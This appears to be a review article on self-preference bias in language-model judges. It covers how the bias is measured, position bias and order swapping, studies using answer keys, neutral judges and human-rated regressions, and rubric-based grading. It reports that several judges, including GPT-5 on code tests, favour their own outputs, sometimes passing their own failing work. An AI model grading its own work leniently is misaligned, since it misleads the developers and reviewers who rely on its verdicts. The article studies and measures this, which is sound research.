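# Self-preference bias when language models evaluate their own outputs

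## What self-preference is and how it is measured

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to favour its own outputs when it evaluates text. Researchers call a model that grades text a judge, or an evaluator. A developer gives the judge a question, one or two answers and an instruction to assess them. Judges now do much of the grading that people used to do in AI development, and they quite often grade their own outputs.

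Using language models as judges became common in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to rank chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Such requests have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Raw agreement somewhat overstates how good a judge is, because some agreement occurs by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and calculated that 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench, the question set from the 2023 study, amounts to about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

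A model can grade its own output in several settings. On a benchmark, the judge may rank a group of models that includes itself. In training, a judge's scores can serve as the reward for another model or for the judge itself. In self-refinement, a model drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it. The newest case is the agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) describes coding agents that review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe to run. At OpenAI, an automatic reviewer checks every pull request, and *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) states that this reviewer and the company's code writer, Codex, are the same underlying model with different tasks. Lenient self-grading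 can put a benchmark leaderboard in the wrong order or let a bug through code review.

### Preference without recognition

Most later work uses the definitions in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts from other models and from people. Self-recognition is its ability to tell its own outputs from those other texts. Both definitions are behavioural and don't imply that the model has any notion of itself. "Self" means only that the same underlying model produced the text and is judging it.

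Some authors define self-preference as unfair, counting it only when human readers find the texts equally good. The broader definition covers any tendency of a model to favour its own output, and experimenters can test separately whether the preference is deserved. This definition is more practical because experimenters can directly observe which text the model chooses.

Under these definitions, a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. Suppose training has left a model with a habit of opening every summary with the most striking number in the article. As a judge, it may well give high marks to summaries that open that way, including its own, without considering who wrote them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes a mechanism of this sort, in which judges give higher scores to text that is close to their own patterns of generation, in effect treating the likelihood of each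 token as a sign of quality. A model could also recognize its own text and still grade it fairly. Panickssery and colleagues investigated whether recognition contributes to self-preference by fine-tuning models to recognize their own summaries.

### Pairwise votes and individual scores

In the pairwise format the judge sees two answers and picks one. Panickssery and colleagues used news summaries. They showed the judge an article with two summaries, one of them its own, kept the authors' names out of the prompt, and asked which summary was better. They then read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the two tokens it could answer with, say "1" and "2", and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. The result is a degree of confidence, which preserves the difference between a judge that barely leans towards its own summary and one that is nearly certain. In the notation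 of Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the preference score for a question x is

s(x, own, other) = P(vote = own | x, own, other)

and the judge's self-preference score is the average of s over all the questions.

Many developers of commercial models do not expose token probabilities, so experimenters testing those models have to count verdicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of all comparisons in which the judge's final verdict favours its own answer. A count is easy to understand, but it gives a verdict at 51 per cent confidence the same weight as one at 99 per cent.

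In the individual format, the judge sees a single answer and either scores it or accepts or rejects it. Panickssery and colleagues asked the judge to rate each summary from one to five and weighted each possible rating by its probability. For example, a judge that puts 0.1 on a three, 0.6 on a four and 0.3 on a five gives a score of 4.2. To compare this format with the pairwise one, they divided the score for the judge's own summary by the sum of its scores for both summaries. If the other summary gets 3.8, the judge's own share is 4.2 / 8.0, or 0.525. These shares cluster around one half, because even a five against a one gives only 0.83, so a small number in the individual format may reflect the same degree of self-preference as a larger one in the pairwise format.

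Whether a model judges outputs in pairs or one at a time can change the finding. All three models in that study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, showed self-preference when comparing summaries in pairs. When scoring one summary at a time, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of it, but Llama 2 gave summaries from every source much the same score. Zheng and colleagues had earlier noted that the number of pairs grows quickly as models are added (15 models make 105 pairings for every question), while single scores can miss fine differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

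### Position bias and the swapped order

In pairwise judging, judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, often the first, which researchers call position bias. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with pairs of very similar answers, both from GPT-3.5, and had each judge compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. Experimenters must account for position bias before measuring self-preference, because if the judge's own answer always came first, the two biases would look the same.

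The remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. In the invented example below, the judge assigns some probability to tokens that are not valid answers, so the last column rescales the probabilities of the two valid answers to sum to 1.

| Order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Own answer second | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

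Taken alone, the top row suggests strong self-preference and the bottom row suggests a preference for the rival. Their average is 0.60, a mild preference for the judge's own answer. A judge influenced only by position would have scored 0.80 and then 0.20, which averages to exactly 0.50.

Averaging is only one way to combine the two answers. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Chen and colleagues also allow the judge to answer "tie", and count a clear verdict in one order over a tie in the other. Under either rule, the example above is a tie because the judge chose the first slot both times, so its mild preference is not recorded. These rules can discard a lot of information when the judge is weak. In the experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, Llama 2 reversed its choice on 89 per cent of pairs when the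 order was swapped, against 58 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 25 per cent for GPT-4. When position has that strong an effect, even the averaged confidence may be close to one half and hide any preference the judge has.

Newer judges are less affected by answer order, though the improvement is uneven. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from one half on MT-Bench, with the built-in reasoning of newer models turned off. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 judges also tested for consistency, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9 per cent of MT-Bench items and on 17 per cent of items from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Small models change their verdicts much more often. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli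 (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, found that four of them did so on between 32 and 50 per cent of JudgeBench pairs. On those pairs, the verdict in the original order was right 47 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 69 per cent on the rest.

A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the same model changed its verdict when the order was swapped, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in the study by Norman and colleagues, yet it reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly. Each experiment on self-preference therefore needs its own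 order swap, even if the judge showed little position bias on other tasks.

### The observations of 2023

After controlling for answer position, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. They used a term from social psychology, self-enhancement bias, for a judge's preference for its own answers, but did not claim to have found it. Both judges also favoured some other models more than people did, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data. A controlled test also looked difficult, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style and be sure that its quality stays the same.

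Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied an older kind of evaluator that scores a summary without generating a verdict. It adds up the log probabilities that its underlying model assigns to each token, given the source article and the preceding tokens, and treats a higher total as a sign of higher quality. Using 20 such evaluators from six model families, they found that evaluators generally gave inflated scores to summaries from their own underlying model, most clearly when no human-written summary was available for comparison. This is a clear case of preference without recognition, since the score measures only how likely the model was to produce the text. The result does not prove unfairness, because many of the evaluators also favoured longer summaries, some model families wrote longer ones, and the human ratings covered too few of the summaries and models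 to show which high scores were undeserved.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models judge one another's answers to 50 questions under anonymous labels. On their measure of "egocentric bias", where random choice scores about 0.24, GPT-4 scored 0.78 and ChatGPT 0.58. When the real model names replaced the labels, GPT-4's score fell to 0.06, but its position bias rose sharply, which makes the two results hard to compare. Koo and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 might choose its own answers because they were better than those of a small model such as Koala, but noted that all the models' answers were about equally similar to the reference answers on an automatic measure. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because two answers can be equally similar to a reference even if only one is right.

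None of the three studies had independent judgments of which answer was better for enough individual questions. A strong model that judges without bias will often pick its own answers, and a mediocre model that is biased toward itself can do so just as often.

### Three explanations of a vote for oneself

The simplest explanation for a judge choosing its own answer is that the answer was better and the judge recognized this. Chen and colleagues call this legitimate self-preference, and call it harmful when the judge chooses its own answer even though the other is better. Distinguishing the two requires a reference label, which is an outside verdict from an answer key, a run of the code, human raters or neutral models.

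A harmful vote may still be an ordinary mistake. Roytburg and colleagues point out that selecting questions the judge answered incorrectly also selects questions it finds hard. They compare the judge to a student who could not solve a problem and then sees it again as multiple choice. The judge may guess or choose a wrong answer that sounds plausible, and would have done the same if another model had written it.

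Self-preference bias in the strict sense is a judge's tendency to favour its own text beyond what merit and error explain. It could come from the judge recognising its own writing, from familiar phrasing, or from values and tastes that a developer trained into both the writing and the judging. Roytburg and colleagues define it as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model.

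A hypothetical example shows how the three fit together. A model and a rival answer the same 100 questions; the model gets 60 right, and the rival gets only the other 40 right. As judge, the model votes for its own answer 70 times. Of those votes, 56 go to correct answers. Their correctness is enough to explain these votes, although a biased judge would have cast many of them too. The other 14 are harmful votes, which go to the model's wrong answers. The experimenter then replaces the model's 40 wrong answers with wrong answers from a third model, and the judge votes for the replacements 11 times. Error on hard questions therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 harmful votes, and the judge's preference for its own text accounts for the other 3.

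## Separating bias from merit on questions with checkable answers

Some questions have a reference label that leaves little room for dispute. A mathematics problem has a known answer, a multiple-choice question has an answer key, and a programming exercise has tests that the code either passes or fails. An experimenter can therefore check which of two answers is right without asking a person or another model to judge.

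If both answers are right or both are wrong, the answer key gives no reason to prefer either, and a judge may reasonably choose the clearer of two correct solutions. The useful comparisons are those with exactly one correct answer, because the key then shows whether a judge's vote for itself was legitimate or harmful.

### Eleven judges and seven fixed opponents

Chen and colleagues used three benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems. MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, from which they drew 1,000 at random. MBPP+ consists of short Python exercises with tests. The eleven judges, all open models from 2024, were four of Meta's Llama models, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the number at the end of a name such as Qwen2.5-72B gives the size in billions.

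Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Some earlier experiments drew judges and opponents from a single pool. Because no model was compared with itself, each judge faced a slightly different set of opponents, and the best model had the weakest set. Using the same opponents for every judge makes the judges comparable, but this set isn't perfectly neutral, since Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are small relatives of the Gemma and Llama judges.

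The judge saw the question and two answers, attributed to "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", but not the answer key. It replied A, B, or T for a tie. The instructions told it to "evaluate the quality of their answers" on mathematics and multiple choice, and asked about accuracy only on code. The key covers only the final answer, while the judge reads the whole response. If an opponent guesses the right option and explains it badly, its answer is still better according to the key. A judge that casts a harmful vote for a well-explained wrong answer may therefore be following its instructions.

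### Three measures

The simplest measure, the self-preference ratio, is the judge's votes for its own answer divided by all comparisons. Ties count in the denominator, so a judge that often declares a tie has a low ratio whatever its leanings. The ratio also mixes deserved and undeserved votes. The other two measures separate them, using only pairs with exactly one correct answer. Let Y = 1 when the judge's own answer is the correct one and Y = 0 when the opponent's is. Then

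legitimate share = votes for own answer with Y = 1 / all votes for own answer

harmful rate = votes for own answer with Y = 0 / all pairs with Y = 0

Chen and colleagues call these the legitimate self-preference ratio and the harmful self-preference propensity. The ratio is the fraction of the judge's votes for itself that were deserved. The propensity is the rate at which the judge voted for itself on questions where it should have voted for its opponent. The two do not add up to one because they have different denominators.

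The table shows the results on MMLU for the smallest and largest judge in each family. Judging accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the correct answer, counting only pairs with exactly one correct answer. All figures are percentages, averaged over the seven opponents.

| Judge | Judging accuracy | Self-preference ratio | Legitimate share | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.2 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 30.1 |
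| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.8 | 57.5 | 88.8 | 73.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.2 | 16.8 | 67.2 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.7 | 18.5 | 69.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 5.4 | 41.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.1 | 52.5 | 84.1 | 73.5 |

The two largest judges voted for themselves far more often than the small ones did, but mostly when their own answer was correct. On MATH500, 97.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate in this sense, as were 96.6 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's. On code, the shares were 85.1 and 81.0 per cent respectively. The self-preference ratio alone would make these two models look like the most biased of the group.

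Qwen2.5-72B looks worse on the harmful rate. On the MMLU questions that it got wrong and its opponent got right, it chose its own answer 73.5 per cent of the time. On MATH500 the rate was 86.2 per cent, the highest for any judge on any of the three benchmarks.

### Better solvers are better judges

Chen and colleagues also found that models that answered the questions more accurately tended to judge them more accurately, with correlations of 0.795, 0.708 and 0.899 on the three benchmarks. They suggest testing a model on a task before using it to grade that task, and sending each kind of question to the judge that answers it best.

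Solving accuracy and judging accuracy are correlated partly because being able to solve an equation helps a model tell which of two solutions is right. But part of the correlation would appear even if the judges could not judge at all. If a model always votes for itself, its judging accuracy on pairs with exactly one correct answer equals the share of those pairs in which its own answer is correct, so a better solver will look like a better judge. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this when it judged its own answers against Mistral-7B's on MATH500. It voted for its own answer every time Mistral-7B was right and it was wrong, but its judging accuracy was still 98.8 per cent because such cases were so rare. High judging accuracy against a weak opponent is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognize its own mistakes.

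### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg and colleagues put the deserved and undeserved votes into one equation. They define a judge's bias as the share of votes it gives itself minus the share it deserves. Let accuracy be the fraction of questions on which the judge's own answer beats the opponent's, with no ties. The equation needs a legitimate rate, which differs from the legitimate share of Chen and colleagues. It is the judge's frequency of voting for itself on the questions it won:

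legitimate rate = votes for own answer with Y = 1 / all pairs with Y = 1

The judge's votes for itself come from the questions it won and from those it lost:

share of votes for itself = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides and collecting terms gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term "unearned credit", meaning the judge's votes for its own inferior answers. They call the second "unrecognized merit", meaning the judge's own superior answers that it did not vote for.

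Suppose a judge wins 70 of 100 questions, with a legitimate rate of 0.9 and a harmful rate of 0.6. It votes for itself on 63 of the 70 questions it won and 18 of the 30 it lost, for a total of 81 votes. It deserved 70, so the excess is 11. The equation gives the same result: 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11. The legitimate share is 63 / 81, or 78 per cent.

The judge was wrong more often than the excess of 11 suggests. It made 25 errors, 18 in its own favour and 7 against itself, and the excess is only the difference between the two. If a judge wins half its questions and has a legitimate rate of 0.7 and a harmful rate of 0.3, its errors cancel completely, so its bias is zero even though 30 votes in 100 are wrong. A judge with an overall bias near zero may therefore be either fair or careless.

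Accuracy also limits how large the bias can get. A judge that wins 95 questions in 100 can have an excess of at most 5, even if it never votes for an opponent. The overall figure will therefore look small for strong models, which is why Chen and colleagues, and later Roytburg and colleagues, concentrate on the harmful rate.

### Why strong models cling to their errors

Stronger models have more justified self-preference and are also more likely to defend a given mistake. Both can be true because strong models make fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak judge wins 40 questions in 100 and loses 60. If it votes for itself on 60 per cent of its wins (the legitimate rate) and 40 per cent of its losses (the harmful rate), it casts 24 deserved votes for itself and 24 undeserved ones. A strong judge that wins 90 questions, with rates of 90 and 80 per cent, casts 81 deserved votes and 8 undeserved ones. The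 strong judge is twice as likely to defend a given error, yet it casts a third as many undeserved votes. Of its votes for itself, 91 per cent are deserved, compared with 50 per cent for the weak judge. Its overall bias is slightly negative, because it votes for itself 89 times but wins 90 questions.

One reason the harmful rate itself goes up with strength is that a strong model's errors are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check answers from generators of differing ability. Weak generators made surface errors, such as self-contradictions, which the checkers easily rejected. Strong generators would miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a tidy but wrong solution. The checkers accepted many of these solutions.

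*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on very difficult mathematics, suggests the same for newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions by all three, and each most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. GPT-5 had more trouble catching Gemini's errors than its own, which is hard to explain by self-preference.

A second reason is that a model tends to repeat its own factual errors when it acts as judge. If it gets a date wrong when answering a history question, it will get the date wrong again when grading, and will mark the opponent's correct date as a mistake. The harmful rate does not separate these errors from favouritism, and a re-analysis of the same data by Roytburg and colleagues attributes most of that rate to ordinary error on hard questions.

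The opponent also makes a large difference. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one only 20.7 per cent of the time when the correct answer came from GPT-4o, but every time when it came from Llama-3.2-1B. This is likely because a very weak model is often right by luck on multiple-choice questions, and its explanation does little to persuade the judge. If so, part of the harmful rate reflects how unconvincing the opponents were.

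The 86.2 per cent on MATH500 is also less reliable than it looks. It is a plain average of seven rates: 100 per cent against five opponents, 53.3 per cent against GPT-4o and 50 per cent against Mistral-Small. Weak opponents seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B has missed, so the rates of 100 per cent rest on very few cases, and the re-analysis by Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 incorrect answers from this model. The trend with size also doesn't hold on code, where Llama-3.3-70B had a harmful rate of 44.1 per cent, almost the same as Llama-3.2-3B at 44.4, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.4. The evidence that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more often is fairly good for mathematics and multiple choice, but weak for code.

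### Newer models and one criterion at a time

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, extended the harmful rate to models from 2025 and to the individual format. Their judges saw one output and one criterion and decided whether the output met it. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, a criterion might be that the text contains no commas. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, each criterion was one of 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether the code would pass.

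They counted how often a judge passed a criterion that the output had in fact failed. They then divided the judge's rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated models:

ratio = wrongly passed share of own failures / wrongly passed share of unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Unlike the plain harmful rate, the ratio does not make a judge that is lenient with everyone look biased.

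On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 to 25. It was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, and several others were close to 1. A judge has a ratio of 20 if it wrongly passes 20 per cent of its own failures and 1 per cent of other models' failures, but also if those rates are 2 and 0.1 per cent. A ratio of 20 therefore does not mean that GPT-5 passed most of its own failures. Very accurate judges can get high ratios partly because they are rarely wrong about other models.

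Pombal and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's failures are just subtler. They grouped the outputs by difficulty, measured by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. For GPT-5 it stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B it fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, where the confidence interval includes 1. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, and perhaps all of it for gpt-oss-120B on the hardest outputs, but it does not explain GPT-5's result.

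On IFEval the effect was much smaller. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The nine open models also judged the IFEval outputs in pairs, and they showed much stronger self-preference that way than when they checked one criterion at a time.

### Reasoning before the verdict

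In the main experiment of Chen and colleagues, the judges had to answer immediately with one letter. In a further test, five of them first reasoned step by step in writing, typically for one to several hundred tokens, and the harmful rate fell for all five on all three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models on the long reasoning of its R1 model. These wrote roughly 400 to 1,500 tokens before a verdict, and their harmful rates were lower still in nearly every case.

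| Judge and benchmark | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 76.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP+ | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 73.4 | 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MBPP+ | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |

The gains were largest on code and smallest on MMLU. That makes sense if reasoning helps mainly by letting the judge rework the problem. A judge can find a bug by tracing a program line by line, but reasoning won't supply a missing fact.

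The middle column is cleaner evidence than the last, because the same model judged the same answers with and without reasoning. In the last column, the reasoning models also wrote their own answers, so the set of errors changed along with the judge. Even the middle column doesn't show whether reasoning reduced favouritism or only made the judges more accurate. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with a control for hard questions, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent.

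Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent. These results need not conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who measured a rate rather than a ratio. For example, reasoning might cut the share of failures that a judge wrongly passes from 40 to 24 per cent for its own outputs, and from 40 to 15 per cent for other models' outputs. The judge would then make fewer errors in its own favour, but its ratio would rise from 1 to 1.6.

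## Separating bias from merit on open-ended writing

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. If two models each draft a letter of complaint, no test will show which letter is better, so an experimenter needs another estimate of quality to tell whether a judge model was right to prefer its own letter. That estimate can come from other language models, from people, or from the pooled scores of all the models in the experiment. In each case, the measured bias depends on the preferences of the people or models that supply the estimate.

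### Subtracting the verdict of neutral judges

The most direct method is to show the same pairs of answers to judges that wrote neither of them. Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. (The experiments with answer keys were the work of a different group, led by Wei-Lin Chen.)

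Researchers paired open models from 2024, such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models in a pair answered 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, in at most 200 words each. Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability counted as its choice. Three models outside the tested group, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, judged the same pairs, and their majority verdict was treated as correct.

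DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give those answers

For example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama-3.1-70B. It gave its answers a win rate of 52.3 per cent, while the gold judges gave them 54.5 per cent, so its DBG score is −2.2 percentage points. Llama gave the same Qwen answers only 50.0 per cent, so a comparison with Llama's judgement alone would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself.

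The subtraction rests on a simple model of voting. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, b the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. Then

probability that the judge votes for its own answer = σ(δ + b)

probability that an unbiased judge does = σ(δ)

DBG score = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all requests

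This works if the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out, and if the judge's bias depends little on the quality gap. It also requires the judge to assess quality as well as the gold judges do, which is doubtful for small models.

Larger models had lower DBG scores. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.4, compared with 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Among Qwen2.5 models that judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, the score fell from 41.7 at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more fairly because they are better at assessing quality. However, a judge can also score high because it is incompetent rather than biased. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50 per cent. If the gold judges give those answers a win rate of 8 per cent, its DBG score is 42, even though it has no self-preference.

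The same bias also produces a lower DBG score for the stronger model in a pair. Suppose the quality gap is 2 and both models have a bias of 1. The stronger model's score is σ(3) − σ(2), or 7 points, and the weaker model's is σ(−1) − σ(−2), or 15 points. So the fall in DBG scores with model size doesn't contradict the finding from answer keys that stronger models more often prefer their own answer when it is wrong. That finding is based only on pairs the judge should lose, whereas the DBG score covers all pairs.

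Many large models' scores are too small to interpret. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of 500 requests, the DBG score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a score of 0.4 or 2.1 is compatible with no bias.

The same caution applies to reasoning models. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared three models that share a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. Each judged its own final answers, without the reasoning, against those of Llama-3.1-70B. The figures are percentages.

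| Judge | Own win rate, by itself | Own win rate, by gold judges | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary chat model | 62.8 | 60.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning model | 53.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning model | 93.0 | 92.4 | 0.6 |

QwQ-32B could not have scored above 7.6, because the gold judges preferred its answers 92.4 per cent of the time. Nothing in the table suggests that training a model to reason removes self-preference, but the figures are too imprecise to show that such training increases it.

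Two further experiments looked at causes. In one, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and the experimenters removed it from the gold panel. With attractive rewrites, the score of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 and that of the 70B base model from 3.3 to 1.4. With humorous rewrites, the score of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. This suggests that part of the preference is for style, which fits the proposal in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is familiar to them. The scores could also have fallen because DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them. The experimenters checked for this with a plot of text embeddings, which showed that the overall meaning had changed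 little but would not reveal a corrected fact or a clearer explanation.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. Meta's and Alibaba's own chat versions, which were trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Shared training data probably makes two models both write and judge more alike, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The score also depends on the task. On German-to-English translation, which leaves less room for style, the base Llama model scored only 2.5 against the base Qwen model.

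To check the gold judges, people compared answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 requests. People preferred the larger model's answer on 63 requests, the gold judges preferred it on 66, and the two agreed on 74. Independent verdicts with the same win rates would agree on about 54, so the gold judges are informative but far from interchangeable with people. Even the larger model's overall win rate differed by 3 points between people and the gold judges, which is more than the DBG score of several large models.

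### A regression on human ratings

When a judge scores one answer at a time, a plain subtraction has another problem. A judge that gives everyone half a point more than people do will seem to overrate itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by fitting one regression to all the judges' scores for all the models' answers:

judge's score = α + c + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

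The constant α is the same for all judges. The term c is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and η adjusts for differences between aspects of quality such as helpfulness and conciseness. "Own" equals 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-bias. "Family" equals 1 when a different model from the same family wrote it, so λ is the family bias. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and every other term is zero. If people give two answers the same score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

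Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on up to six aspects of quality. Three trained annotators also scored each answer, and their average served as the human score. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

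These biases are small, but so are the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about the size of the self-bias. Most models favoured their own outputs more on open-ended questions than on summaries, and the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the most self-bias when judging logical correctness.

The regression depends on reliable human scores. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. These figures are low partly because nearly all scores were high, and all three annotators gave the same score 81 per cent of the time. Still, noisy human scores can create apparent self-bias. Suppose an unbiased judge's own answers are 0.10 better than the others, β should be 0.8, and half the variation in the human scores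 is noise. The judge will score its own answers 0.08 higher, but the regression will estimate β at 0.4. It will therefore attribute only 0.04 of the difference to quality and the other 0.04 to self-bias, which is twice the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An error of this kind would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models look biased against themselves. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but the positive result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, does not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also removed one model family at a time from the experiment and replaced the human scores with the average score from that family's judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves. Controlling for answer length made almost no difference.

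### Marking separate criteria

A rubric splits a broad question about quality into narrow ones. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, the judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion on a list, such as telling the user to go to hospital, instead of rating the reply's overall quality. Some criteria describe faults, and a reply that meets them loses points.

Rubrics produced less self-preference than pairwise comparison on IFEval, but Pombal and colleagues found that they did no better than asking the judge for a single overall score. Presenting one criterion at a time also produced slightly more self-preference than presenting the whole list. Rubrics might reduce self-preference by leaving less to taste, but these results suggest that the main benefit may come from not putting the judge's own answer next to another model's.

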